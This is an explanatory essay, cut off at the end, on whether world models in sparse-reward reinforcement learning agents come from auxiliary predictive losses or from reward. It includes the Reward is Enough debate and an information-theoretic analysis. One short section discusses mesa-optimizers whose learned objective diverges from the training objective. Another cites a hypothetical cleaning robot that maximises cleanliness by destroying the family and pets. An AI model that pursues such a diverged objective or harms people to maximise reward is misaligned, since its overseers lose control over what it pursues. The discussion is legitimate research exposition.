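# Auxiliary predictive losses and reward as sources of world models in sparse-reward agents

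## Sparse rewards, world models and what it means for one to come from a loss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The reward is a number from the agent's environment (a video game, a maze, a robot's workbench) that measures how well the agent is doing. In many tasks, the reward is zero on almost every step and non-zero only on rare events, such as reaching a goal. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Long runs of zeros carry little information, so engineers usually also train the agent's network to reconstruct, predict or tell apart its observations. Agents trained in both ways often hold information about how their environment works, which is called a world model. One explanation is that the world model comes mostly or entirely from the added tasks rather than from reward. Whether that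 is right depends a good deal on what it means for a world model to "come from" one training signal and not another.

### The agent and what trains it

At each step the agent receives an observation, for instance a camera image, and takes an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward and the next observation. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment *t* onwards, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

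G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ = 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and to 0.84 at 17. A value function estimates the expected return from a given situation under a given policy. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

In modern agents a neural network computes both the policy and the value estimates. A loss is a formula that scores the network's errors, and its gradient shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. Training repeats these small adjustments many times. The reward gradient is the change in weights that comes from a loss computed from reward, whether that loss trains the policy, the value estimate or a prediction of the reward itself. Value learning, for example, moves the estimate V(s) for the current situation slightly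 towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. This update also runs on steps with zero reward, but before the first success the network can learn from it only that every situation has zero value. When rewards are very sparse, the first success may never come, as Hare (2019) points out in *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, and then the agent never learns the task.

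The encoder is the part of the network that turns observations into internal features. Those features are the representation, and the policy and value estimates run on them. An auxiliary loss is a training objective that engineers add to the reward objective and whose gradients also change this shared network. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) treats the whole as one combined objective,

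L = L(RL) + λ·L(aux),

where the weight λ sets how much the auxiliary part counts. Auxiliary tasks shape the representation indirectly, as Echchahed and Castro (2025) put it in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*: nobody may want the predicted image for its own sake, but the prediction has to run through the encoder, so the encoder changes. Engineers can also keep a training signal out of part of the network. A stop-gradient lets values pass forward as usual and blocks the gradient on its way back.

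### Twenty rooms, two levers in each

Suppose an agent passes through 20 rooms in a fixed order and pulls one of two levers in each. Every lever visibly changes its room. In room 7, for example, the left lever lights a lamp and the right one lowers a shutter. The agent moves on whichever lever it pulls. After the last room, it receives a reward of 1 if all 20 choices were right and 0 otherwise. The right combination is the same in every episode. An agent that pulls levers at random finds it about once in a million episodes.

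Two published tasks closely resemble the lever task. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the classical "combination lock", in which the agent chooses between two actions at each step and is rewarded only at the end of an unbroken run of good choices. A single bad choice leads to a dead state. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), the agent flips one bit of a string per step and receives −1 on every step until the string matches a target. Standard algorithms fail there beyond about 40 bits because they never receive any reward other than −1. Reward is also rare in the lever task, but the agent sees images as well. In each episode, a network that learns from reward gets one number, nearly always zero, while a network that learns to predict images gets 20 before-and-after pairs.

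An agent needs only a table with 20 entries, one lever per room, to collect the reward every time. To estimate values accurately, it also needs to know how many rooms are left and whether every pull so far was right. With γ = 0.99 and the right policy, the value is about 0.83 (0.99 to the 19th power) on entering room 1 and rises to 1 in room 20, but it falls to 0 after any wrong pull. The agent doesn't need to know what a lit lamp looks like for either task.

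### What counts as a world model

A world model is internal structure that carries information about how observations or states change and how they depend on actions. Common usage is looser. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that people have applied it to learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

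An explicit world model is a separate network that engineers train to predict what follows an action and can then run forward as a simulator. Given a picture of room 7 and the action "left", it should output a picture with the lamp on. Its predictions, chained through all 20 rooms, form an imagined episode called a rollout. An implicit world model is predictive information inside a policy or value network that was not built to output predictions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between simulating futures and encoding knowledge in learned representations. The survey *World Models* (2026) stresses that model-free agents, which learn a policy or value function directly from experience, have no built-in simulator. That leaves open whether they develop an implicit model.

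Finding an explicit model mostly means comparing its rollouts with what actually happens. Long rollouts are a harder test than single steps because each prediction builds on the errors of the one before. A fair test also includes actions the agent rarely takes.

Identifying an implicit model takes more care. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple and typically linear function, to read some fact off the network's activations. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set out conditions under which a successful probe is evidence of a world model. They call a model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same fact straight off the input. A probe that detects the lit lamp while the agent stands in room 7 fails this condition because the lamp is visible in the input. If the probe still detects the lamp from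 room 12, where it is out of view, the network has retained information about it. They call a model "emergent" only if the fact is not a trivial consequence of the output either. This rules out a probe for "the left lever is the correct one here" in a trained policy, since it would merely read off the action.

Even then the network might never use the information, so Li and colleagues add an intervention to test whether it does. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one. In the rooms, the equivalent test would be to overwrite the feature that stands for "an earlier pull was wrong" and see whether the value estimate drops to zero.

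These criteria cover only the representation of states; Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work. A network could therefore meet all of them and still have no information, before the agent pulls a lever, about what the lever will do. That information is half of what the definition above requires. Li and colleagues also do not infer a model from good performance, and the 20-entry table shows why, since it scores perfectly but contains nothing about lamps or shutters.

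### Having a model without planning

Planning means using a model to compare courses of action before taking one, and an agent can have a model without planning. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes three uses of a learned model. In decision-time planning, the agent searches over possible futures before each action. In background planning, the agent trains its policy on imagined episodes and then acts without searching. In the third use, the model serves only as an auxiliary signal that improves the encoder during training, and the agent never simulates anything with it.

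So an agent might predict every lamp and shutter perfectly and still pull its levers by reflex. It also could not plan its way to the reward with image predictions alone, because the right combination is not visible in any room and a planner needs some prediction of reward or value to tell a good imagined episode from a bad one.

Even in agents that search, the search may matter less than expected. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns to model only the aspects of the future relevant to planning, then searches with that model. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) removed or altered parts of MuZero and found that search helped mostly during training, by providing better policy targets and more informative data. At evaluation, search improved generalization to new situations only slightly,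 and only when the model was highly accurate.

### Four senses of "source"

People who say that a world model comes from some signal may mean any of four things, and different experiments bear on each.

1. In the *gradient* sense, it comes from the signal whose gradients changed the weights that hold it. One can mostly settle this from the training code, by tracing which losses reach which weights. Echchahed and Castro sort methods along this line when they separate encoders that train jointly with the policy or value objective from encoders that train independently of it.
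2. In the *necessity* sense, it comes from the signal without which it would be absent. The test is to train again with that signal removed. Two signals can each be sufficient, in which case neither is necessary.
3. In the *content* sense, it comes from the signal that decided what the model includes and leaves out. *Reinforcement Learning* describes how this can go wrong under the name "objective mismatch": a network of limited size that minimises image error may spend its capacity on the background and miss a small moving object that matters for control, simply because the background makes up more of the picture. MuZero's training targets are rewards, values and policies, so there reward has a large part in choosing the content.
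4. In the *experience* sense, it comes from the signal that determined which data the agent collected. A network can only model what it has met, and the policy determines what it meets.

The lever example shows how the answers can differ. In one design, the agent's encoder and image predictor train only on predicting the next picture, and a stop-gradient blocks gradients from the policy, so all their gradients come from the predictive loss. That loss is also necessary in this design, and it determines what the model represents, including the wallpaper. Random pulling exposes the network to both levers in every room long before the first reward, so reward hasn't shaped the agent's experience either.

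If the only change is that each door now needs the right lever, as in the combination lock, an agent pulling levers at random reaches room 20 in one episode out of 524,288. Its predictor becomes very good at room 1 but gets almost no data on the last few rooms. Once the policy has found the reward, the agent walks through all 20 rooms in every episode. The predictor then gets images of the late rooms because of reward, even though it receives no reward gradients.

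The loss that supplies most of the gradient can also differ from the loss that determines what the model represents. Suppose the auxiliary loss trains the network to predict its own later features instead of pictures, and reward gradients reach the encoder. After enough successes, those features might hold little besides the room number and whether all pulls so far were right. The predictive loss could then supply most of the gradient even though reward had determined what the features contain.

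Showing that a loss is necessary for a world model takes separate evidence, because some tasks may require a world model whatever the training method. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned a world model if it stays within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on a sufficiently wide range of long-horizon goals. The theorem doesn't establish which training signal produced the model. An agent that only ever faces one fixed combination of levers is far from meeting the theorem's condition.

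### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that reward contributes nothing to the world model. This is very hard to satisfy in all four senses, and the example of the rooms with locked doors already contradicts it, because reward there affects the agent's experience. If the claim is only about gradients, an engineer can make it true with a stop-gradient that keeps reward gradients out of the world model. Such an agent can show that a world model forms without reward gradients, but reward may still have influenced which data the agent collected.

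The weak form is that most of the training signal is predictive. This is far easier to believe of sparse-reward agents, although it depends on how the signal is measured. The lever agent's targets in each episode are 20 pictures and one reward value, so most of them are predictive. If we measure gradient size instead, the answer depends on λ, which an engineer picks. The agent also needs the reward to succeed, because no number of lamp pictures contains the combination. The weak form can be true even if reward determines the model's content or which rooms the agent sees.

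### Learned optimizers

The question also matters for AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on internal structure, so the 20-entry table is not an optimizer, despite its perfect score. The base objective is the one training uses to select or adjust the network. In reinforcement learning this is generally the expected return, though with an auxiliary loss the gradient steps follow the weighted sum given earlier. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer, and its objective may differ from the base objective. For example, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching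 doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, and that afterwards heads for red objects.

Searching over plans requires predicting where each plan leads. If an auxiliary loss has already trained the agent to make these predictions, selection by reward only has to produce the search and the objective, so a mesa-optimizer might arise even where reward is very sparse. If reward has to produce the predictions too, all three must be learned from a single number per episode that is rarely non-zero, and a mesa-optimizer seems correspondingly less likely.

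## Whether maximising reward is enough to produce knowledge of the world

The lever agent can earn every reward while its network contains nothing about lamps or shutters, so reward may seem a poor source of knowledge. The best-known case for the opposite view is *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward. A textbook chapter, artint.info's *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, opens with this hypothesis and lists the abilities as knowledge, learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation. The hypothesis covers world models because they are a kind of knowledge.

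### From reward to abilities

Silver and his co-authors argue that a rich environment makes many different demands on any agent that seeks reward in it, and that an agent which collects reward well there must have the abilities to meet those demands. They conclude that perception, knowledge and other abilities arise because they help the agent get reward, so nobody has to set a separate objective for each.

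The first example is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To stay fed, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, choose where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead rivals who might steal them. The second is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. It needs perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to keep track of where things are, language to predict mess from what people say, and social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. The particular reward matters little to the argument, and could instead be survival time for the squirrel or positive user feedback for the robot. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected might lead an agent to learn about tides or build a company that collects pebbles.

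Whether maximising reward produces knowledge of the world depends mostly on the environment. In the original lever task, the agent could earn the reward with a fixed table. Suppose instead that a picture on the wall of each room shows how the room should look when the agent leaves, and that the pictures change every episode. The reward is still a single 1 at the end, but the agent can no longer earn it reliably with a fixed table. It now needs information about which lever lights the lamp and which lowers the shutter. *General agents contain world models* formalises this inference from performance to knowledge.

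An agent that pulls levers at random in this new task still succeeds only about once in a million episodes. So a task can require knowledge that its reward rarely helps the agent learn. Whether that counts against the hypothesis depends on what "enough" means.

### Purpose, training signal and practical route

On the weakest reading, reward is the *purpose* of an agent's abilities, which exist because they help the agent get reward. This reading is compatible with any training method. Sutton defended roughly this reading of the paper in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Hanson asked whether the paper should have explained how agents make models. Sutton replied that it couldn't, because it was about the problem, not how to solve it. He said that "You need a model in order to get a reward," so reward specifies the problem well enough to drive the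 creation of the model.

*Reward is Enough* is compatible with training on an auxiliary loss alongside the reward. It doesn't make the much stronger claim that reward is the only *training signal*, which would mean that every useful change in the network's weights comes from a reward gradient and that auxiliary losses are superfluous. It defines knowledge as information inside the agent, and allows that some of it may be innate and some may be in functions that predict features of future observations. It does reject prediction and unsupervised learning (learning patterns in data without labels or rewards) as sufficient on their own, because neither provides a way to choose actions.

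Silver and his co-authors also propose reward maximisation as a practical route to intelligence. They conjecture that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agents would develop intelligence if they learned to maximise reward in complex environments. TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) presents this as an alternative to formulating and solving many separate, complicated problems. But Silver and his co-authors give no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need, which is most of the difficulty when rewards are sparse.

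An agent that learns to predict images because the predictions help it gain reward fits the purpose reading and contradicts the training-signal reading. The purpose reading doesn't cover which gradients changed the weights, but if it is right, we should expect the agent's knowledge to be useful for gaining reward. It wouldn't explain why an image predictor also models details irrelevant to reward, such as wallpaper.

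The two readings coincide if good prediction counts as a reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses internal rewards of this kind, based on Karl Friston's principle that self-organising systems minimise free energy, an upper bound on how surprising their observations are. The better the agent suppresses surprise, the more reward it gets. But if every predictive loss counts as reward, "reward is enough" becomes almost impossible to deny and no longer helps distinguish reward from predictive losses as sources of world models. The two also work differently in training, because an internal reward gives the agent a reason to seek out some observations over others, while an auxiliary loss changes the encoder using whatever observations the agent already has.

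The purpose reading has a related weakness. Roitblat complains in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its authors repeat it where they should give specific evidence. This criticism seems fair, at least of the purpose reading, because one can usually think of a reward that any ability an animal has would serve.

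### The reward hypothesis is about goals

Sutton's older reward hypothesis sounds similar to reward-is-enough, but it is about which goals a reward can express rather than which abilities result from maximising it. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, keep the two apart and work out exactly when the older one is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth concerns time. If the same step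 *t* comes before each of two histories, the strength of preference between them must change by a factor γ(t) that depends only on that step. Together the axioms give

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where *h* is a history, *t·h* is the same history with the step *t* placed in front, and *u* is its utility. This is the return from the previous section with a discount that may vary from step to step.

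Some goals may not meet these conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that completeness requires being able to compare every pair of outcomes, which excludes anyone who holds that happiness and justice can't be compared.

How well a reward expresses a goal doesn't determine what an agent learns. A reward can express a goal perfectly, as in the lever task, and the agent may still learn little about its surroundings. A robot might also learn to see from a cruder reward, even if a person's real goals violate an axiom.

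### Objections to the argument

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes the word "must" in the kitchen example. A robot that maximises cleanliness could instead destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, someone has to impose constraints. If they are written into the reward or the environment, a human supplies the knowledge and has to check it again whenever a new pet or child joins the household. Glukhov also thinks it absurd to expect a robot to learn such prohibitions by trial and error.

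This objection is strong as a point about safety but weaker as one about knowledge, because the destructive robot needs to know a lot about kitchens and people to carry out its plan. The example does show that an agent may be able to simplify its environment, which a squirrel can't do. Once the kitchen is empty, keeping it clean requires very little, so the first premise no longer holds.

Glukhov further argues that the hypothesis revives behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Silver and his co-authors had already answered that reinforcement learning lets an agent construct and use internal state. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted internal states but gave them a secondary role. Sutton told Hanson that the old ban on talking about what happens inside the mind can't apply to a field that studies exactly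 that. Sutton's point seems right insofar as the question is about world models, which are internal by definition.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the assumption that one number can represent everything an agent should care about. Objectives are usually combined in a weighted sum, but no choice of weights gives some good compromises the highest total. Suppose a cleaning robot can score 10 for speed and 0 for care, 0 for speed and 10 for care, or 4 for each. If the weights add up to one, the balanced option always totals 4, while one of the lopsided options totals at least 5. A designer could fix this case by using the lower of the two scores as the reward at the end of each episode. Other preferences can't be captured by any single number, such as a strict priority in which no amount of speed makes up for the smallest loss of care.

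Sutton doesn't accept that people have several ultimate goals. In his view, someone torn between an expensive car and a better home is choosing between strategies for getting one reward, and the world forces the trade-off. Whether or not that reply works for human motivation, the dispute matters less for world models, because Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward can be enough for "knowledge and learning". They do raise one problem with the content of that knowledge, which is that an agent that has observed only its current reward has no basis for adapting if the reward changes substantially. In the rooms, an agent whose features contain only the room number and whether every pull so far was right would have to start again if the reward came to depend on lit lamps.

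Steven Byrnes (2021) raises the objection closest to the question of auxiliary losses. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he argues that different parts of a mind need different training signals. A young songbird, for example, has to learn to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward the better the song sounds. The part that decides whether to practise or look for food needs nearly the opposite, since a bird that sings badly has more reason to practise. A single reward sent to both parts would train one of them wrongly. According to Byrnes, evolution solved this by sending them separate signals.

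His other example concerns perception. Imagine a brain in which any bad event adjusts every connection to make that event less likely. Ned, who has such a brain, is camping when he hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, as intended, but he is also less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Byrnes says brains avoid this sort of wishful thinking by keeping much of their processing away from the main reward signal, and that low-level sensory processing seems to run on prediction alone.

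The spider example is a good argument against training perception to increase reward, but a weaker one against using reward gradients of any kind. Value learning trains the network to estimate the return accurately, and a network that failed to detect spiders would make worse estimates whenever spiders did harm. A value loss can therefore train an encoder to detect spiders, but only after the agent has met some. Byrnes anticipates a different reply, that a system with many components and signals is still reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated. He accepts this but says it isn't the impression he got from the paper. Sutton's comments to Hanson suggest that at least one of the paper's authors may have meant something close to it.

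Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had made a quantitative version of the complaint in 2016. If intelligence is a cake, he said, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. He later replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", which means learning to predict some parts of the data from others. The cake comparison is about how much information each kind of training provides per example. It counts against the training-signal reading, and against the practical route wherever rewards are sparse. It does not count against the purpose reading, because reward could still define what the learning is for even if it provides little information.

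### Evolution and AlphaZero

Evolution is the most natural reply to doubts that a sparse signal can produce much. Natural selection depends on reproduction, which gives very little feedback over a lifetime, yet it has produced eyes, memory and language. When Hanson doubted that simple rewards could explain why people sing or dance, Sutton replied that evolution and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had both produced enormous complexity from a simple goal.

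Byrnes thinks the appeal to evolution treats two processes as one. If "reward" means reproductive success over many generations, the hypothesis is trivially true, since humans exist. If it means the signal that trains one brain during one lifetime, he considers it mostly false, because brains also learn by prediction and from several other signals. Vamplew and colleagues similarly distinguish evolution, which optimises for reproductive fitness, from the organisms it produces, which pursue food, water, company and relief from pain and need not represent reproduction as a goal.

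So evolution supports only the claim that selection on a sparse signal can produce a learner that then gets most of its knowledge from richer signals. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an animal with taste receptors for particular nutrients gets immediate feedback from its food, long before the food affects its survival. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search*, mentioned earlier for its combined objective, does something similar on a small scale. It uses an evolutionary search over possible auxiliary losses and keeps those that lead to higher reward. Reward determines which loss trains the encoder, but the encoder still gets its knowledge through the auxiliary gradient.

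AlphaZero is a cleaner case of learning within one agent. As Sutton explained to Hanson, the reward in chess is zero until the end of the game, and until then the program relies on its value function. Reward alone taught it a great deal about which positions are good. But its programmers gave it the rules of the game, so it never had to learn what follows from a move, and it isn't evidence that reward produces a world model in the sense used here. MuZero is much better evidence because it had to learn its own model from rewards, values and policies. Self-play also gives a result after every game, so AlphaZero never went through anything like a million episodes without a success.

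### Silver and Sutton since 2021

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that relying on data written by humans will limit AI's progress, and that agents should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They say rewards should come from measurable consequences, such as exam results or profit, more than from a person's judgement of a proposed action. They also suggest that an agent could plan with a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including the reward. The agent's aim is still to maximise reward, but it doesn't have to learn from reward alone.

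Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that large language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and he denied that they have a world model in the sense that matters to him. Many researchers dispute this. He also listed four parts of an agent: a policy, a value function, a perception component and a model of how the world changes. He said the agent should learn this model from everything it senses, not just from reward, though he called reward a small but crucial part of the model.

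Sutton's position here is very close to the weak form of the claim about auxiliary losses, even though he co-wrote *Reward is Enough*. It isn't obviously a change of mind. He had already told Hanson in 2021 that people value understanding the world separately from benefits such as food, and that understanding it means predicting and controlling one's stream of data. He still defines the goal by a single number. He and LeCun disagree about a good deal, but they largely agree that an agent should not learn its world model from reward alone.

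## How much a sparse scalar reward can teach a network

Sutton and LeCun argue that an agent should not learn its world model from reward alone. A sparse reward provides little information. If the reward only separates success from failure, the amount of information has an exact upper limit that depends on how often the agent succeeds.

### Bits per episode

Information theory measures how much one learns from an event by how surprising the event was. An event of probability q carries −log2 q bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a certainty carries none. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a success carries −log2 p bits and a failure carries −log2(1 − p). Weighting the two by how often they happen gives the average per episode:

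H(p) = −p·log2 p − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

On average, an algorithm can gain no more information from the success-or-failure signal than the uncertainty about the outcome before the signal arrived. This limit peaks at 1 bit, when the probability of success, p, is 1/2.

A learner that is shown the right answer gains −log2 p bits, where p is the probability that it would have chosen that answer anyway. An untrained language model that has to pick the right word out of 100,000 gains 16.6 bits from seeing the word. If it guesses and finds out only whether the guess was right, it gains at most 0.00018 bits per guess.

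| Chance of success | Bits per episode from reward, at most | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1/100 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 1/1,048,576 (the 20 levers) | 0.00002 | 20 |

For the lever agent, a failure rules out one combination in 1,048,576 and provides about 0.0000014 bits of information, while a success provides 20. Over the million or so episodes before the first random success, the limit adds up to about 21 bits, just over the 20 needed to specify the combination. So the reward contains everything the agent needs to know about which levers earn reward, but nearly all of that information comes in a single episode, and the agent may wait a very long time for it.

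The comparison reverses once the agent usually succeeds. At p = 0.9, the reward carries up to 0.47 bits and the right answer only 0.15. But an agent that starts at p = 1/100,000 needs nearly five tenfold increases in its success rate to reach p = 1/2, and during the first three the reward carries less than a tenth of a bit per episode. If each tenfold increase takes about the same amount of computation, those three use more than half of the computation needed to reach p = 1/2.

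The frequency of reward is only a rough guide to how hard learning will be. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a different measure, information sparsity, which describes how little information the agent's actions carry about its returns under its current policy. AlphaZero gets no reward until the end of a game, but the result against an equally strong opponent is hard to predict, so each game can provide about one bit of information. The constant reward of −1 in *Hindsight Experience Replay* is not sparse in frequency, but the bit-flipping agent learns no more from it than it would from zeros.

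A reward with more possible values can carry more information per episode. If an agent can reach its goal at any of 1,000 steps, a reward that depends on arrival time can provide up to 10 additional bits, but only in successful episodes.

### What a picture is worth

In the same episode, the lever agent sees 20 pictures of rooms it has just changed. If each picture is 64 by 64 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, it takes 98,304 bits to store, so an image predictor gets almost two million bits of targets per episode. That is about a hundred billion times the 0.00002 bits from the reward, but this ratio greatly overstates the advantage of prediction.

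A network can learn from a picture only what it could not already predict, so the picture's storage size is the wrong measure of how much the network can learn from it. Neighbouring pixels mostly have similar colours, and most of a room looks the same before and after the lever moves. Random noise stays unpredictable, but there is nothing in it to learn.

Toby Ord makes the same correction for text in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picking one out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that knows only how common each token is can still learn about 11 bits from the next one, and Ord estimates that a model late in training can learn about 3. Images probably need a much larger correction, because much of each frame repeats the last one.

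The lever task has only 40 lever effects to learn, two per room. After ten episodes of random pulling, the agent has a 96% chance of having seen all of them, and later pictures contain almost nothing new. So a better comparison is between about ten episodes for everything the agent can learn from the pictures and about a million for what it can learn from the reward. In the original task, the pictures and the reward provide different information, because no picture contains any part of the combination.

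Prediction and reward can teach the agent the same thing in the variant where a picture on the wall shows how each room should look. The agent needs to know which lever produces which change, which is about one bit per room, or 20 bits in total, if it can already recognise the pictures. It can learn this by watching the rooms for about ten episodes or by waiting for a random success. Prediction is a hundred thousand times faster here, but the agent still needs reward to learn that matching the picture is the goal.

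### The gradient when every return is zero

The bound applies to an ideal learner that wastes nothing. Neural networks learn by gradient steps, and before the first success these steps contain even less. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, runs an episode and then moves the policy's weights in the direction

g = R · Σ ∇ log π(a | o),

where R is the return of the episode, π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gave to an action it took after observing o, and the sum runs over all steps. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in weights that increases a quantity fastest. After a success, the update makes every action in the episode more likely. If R = 0, then g is exactly zero, whatever the agent saw or did. Averaging over 1,000 failed episodes still gives zero, and for the lever agent about 999 in every 1,000 batches of that size contain no success.

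The true gradient is not zero. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number θ(i) per room, which sets the probability π(i) of the right lever through the logistic function. The chance of success is then the product of the 20 probabilities, J = π(1)·π(2)·…·π(20), and

∂J/∂θ(i) = J · (1 − π(i)).

At the start, this equals 2^−21, or about 0.0000005. REINFORCE's estimate is correct on average, but it is 0 in nearly every episode and 1/2 for each room in about one episode per million.

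Most agents subtract a baseline from the return to get the advantage, so that only results better than expected make an action more likely. If the baseline is the batch's average return and every attempt in the batch fails, the returns and the baseline are all zero, so the gradient stays zero. The same happens when a language model fails every attempt at a problem.

An untrained value network makes a less tidy baseline. It might output 0.03 in one room and −0.02 in the next, so the gradient is no longer zero. The agent becomes slightly less likely to repeat what it did in the first of these rooms and slightly more likely to repeat what it did in the other. But these pushes cancel on average, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

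Σ π(a | o) · ∇ log π(a | o) = Σ ∇π(a | o) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums now run over the possible actions. Methods that judge an action by comparing the value estimates before and after it do push the policy in a consistent direction, but only towards situations that the random initial weights happen to overrate. Engineers often also add an entropy bonus, which favours policies that keep their choices varied. Its gradient pulls the lever probabilities back towards 50:50 and would do so in any task. The weights can therefore move a good deal before the first success without the agent learning anything about what earns reward.

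### Features that fade

Until the agent finds a reward, its value network is trained to predict zero at every step. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can damage the network's ability to learn from a reward when one arrives.

Their mathematical argument concerns a simplified network. Several output heads estimate the value of each state as a weighted sum of shared features, and each head has its own fixed random weights. A single head can output zero if positive and negative contributions cancel. The more independent heads there are, the fewer ways remain for all of them to output zero, until the only one left is for the features themselves to be zero. In the limit of infinitely many heads and very small gradient steps, and with reward always zero, the table of features Φ changes as

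dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ, so that Φ(t) = exp(−t(I − γP))·Φ(0),

where P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state and I is the identity matrix. Since γ is below 1, every part of Φ decays to zero. Lyle and colleagues note that real networks take larger steps and don't usually have such ensembles of heads, so this is a reason to expect the effect and not a proof that it occurs in practice.

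Lyle and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and measured their feature rank, the number of independent directions that the features of the network's last hidden layer span over 5,000 sampled states, ignoring very small ones. A network with a low feature rank can't easily assign different values to different states by changing its output weights. They mainly compared Pong, where points come often, with Montezuma's Revenge, where reward is very rare. Feature rank declined consistently only in sparse-reward games. The decline was worst in QR-DQN, an agent with many outputs that estimate the distribution of the return, as expected from the argument about many heads.

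When Pong was made sparser by removing the penalty for conceding a point, one unlucky run lost nearly all its features and began to learn the game only after they had recovered. Across the Atari games where Rainbow, a stronger agent, stays below human level, runs with low feature rank reached less than half of the average human score. High rank did not guarantee a good score. The link between low rank and low scores is a correlation, and it may partly reflect agents that had little to learn from.

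The better evidence comes from an intervention by Lyle and colleagues, who added ten extra outputs to the network and trained them to keep reproducing, at a larger scale, what they had output before training began. On Montezuma's Revenge, this greatly improved Rainbow. It also helped a double DQN agent that explores only by occasional random actions and never scored without the extra outputs. Towards the end of training, double DQN with the extra outputs did better than Rainbow without them. Across 57 Atari games, the method improved Rainbow's overall performance, although it slowed learning in some, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed much of that slowdown.

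The targets for the extra outputs came from a randomly initialised network, so they contained no information about the consequences of any action. Training on them still made a sparse-reward agent perform much better. An auxiliary loss can evidently help by keeping the network trainable, so a higher score after adding a predictive loss is not in itself evidence that the agent has learned a world model from it.

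Researchers now often describe the wider problem as loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, list it among the obstacles to larger reinforcement learning networks, together with sparse data, unstable training and barely used parameters. Larger networks seem less prone to it. In a separate test, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 30 successive sets of random targets for 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks got worse at fitting new targets, while networks with around a million parameters got better.

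### What the bound leaves out

In value learning, one reward can produce many training targets, so the calculation so far may seem to understate how much the network can learn from it. After the lever agent's first success, its value estimate for room 20 rises towards 1. The next time it trains on that episode, the target for room 19 is 0.99 times the estimate for room 20, which is no longer zero. Repeating this carries the signal back to room 1 without another success.

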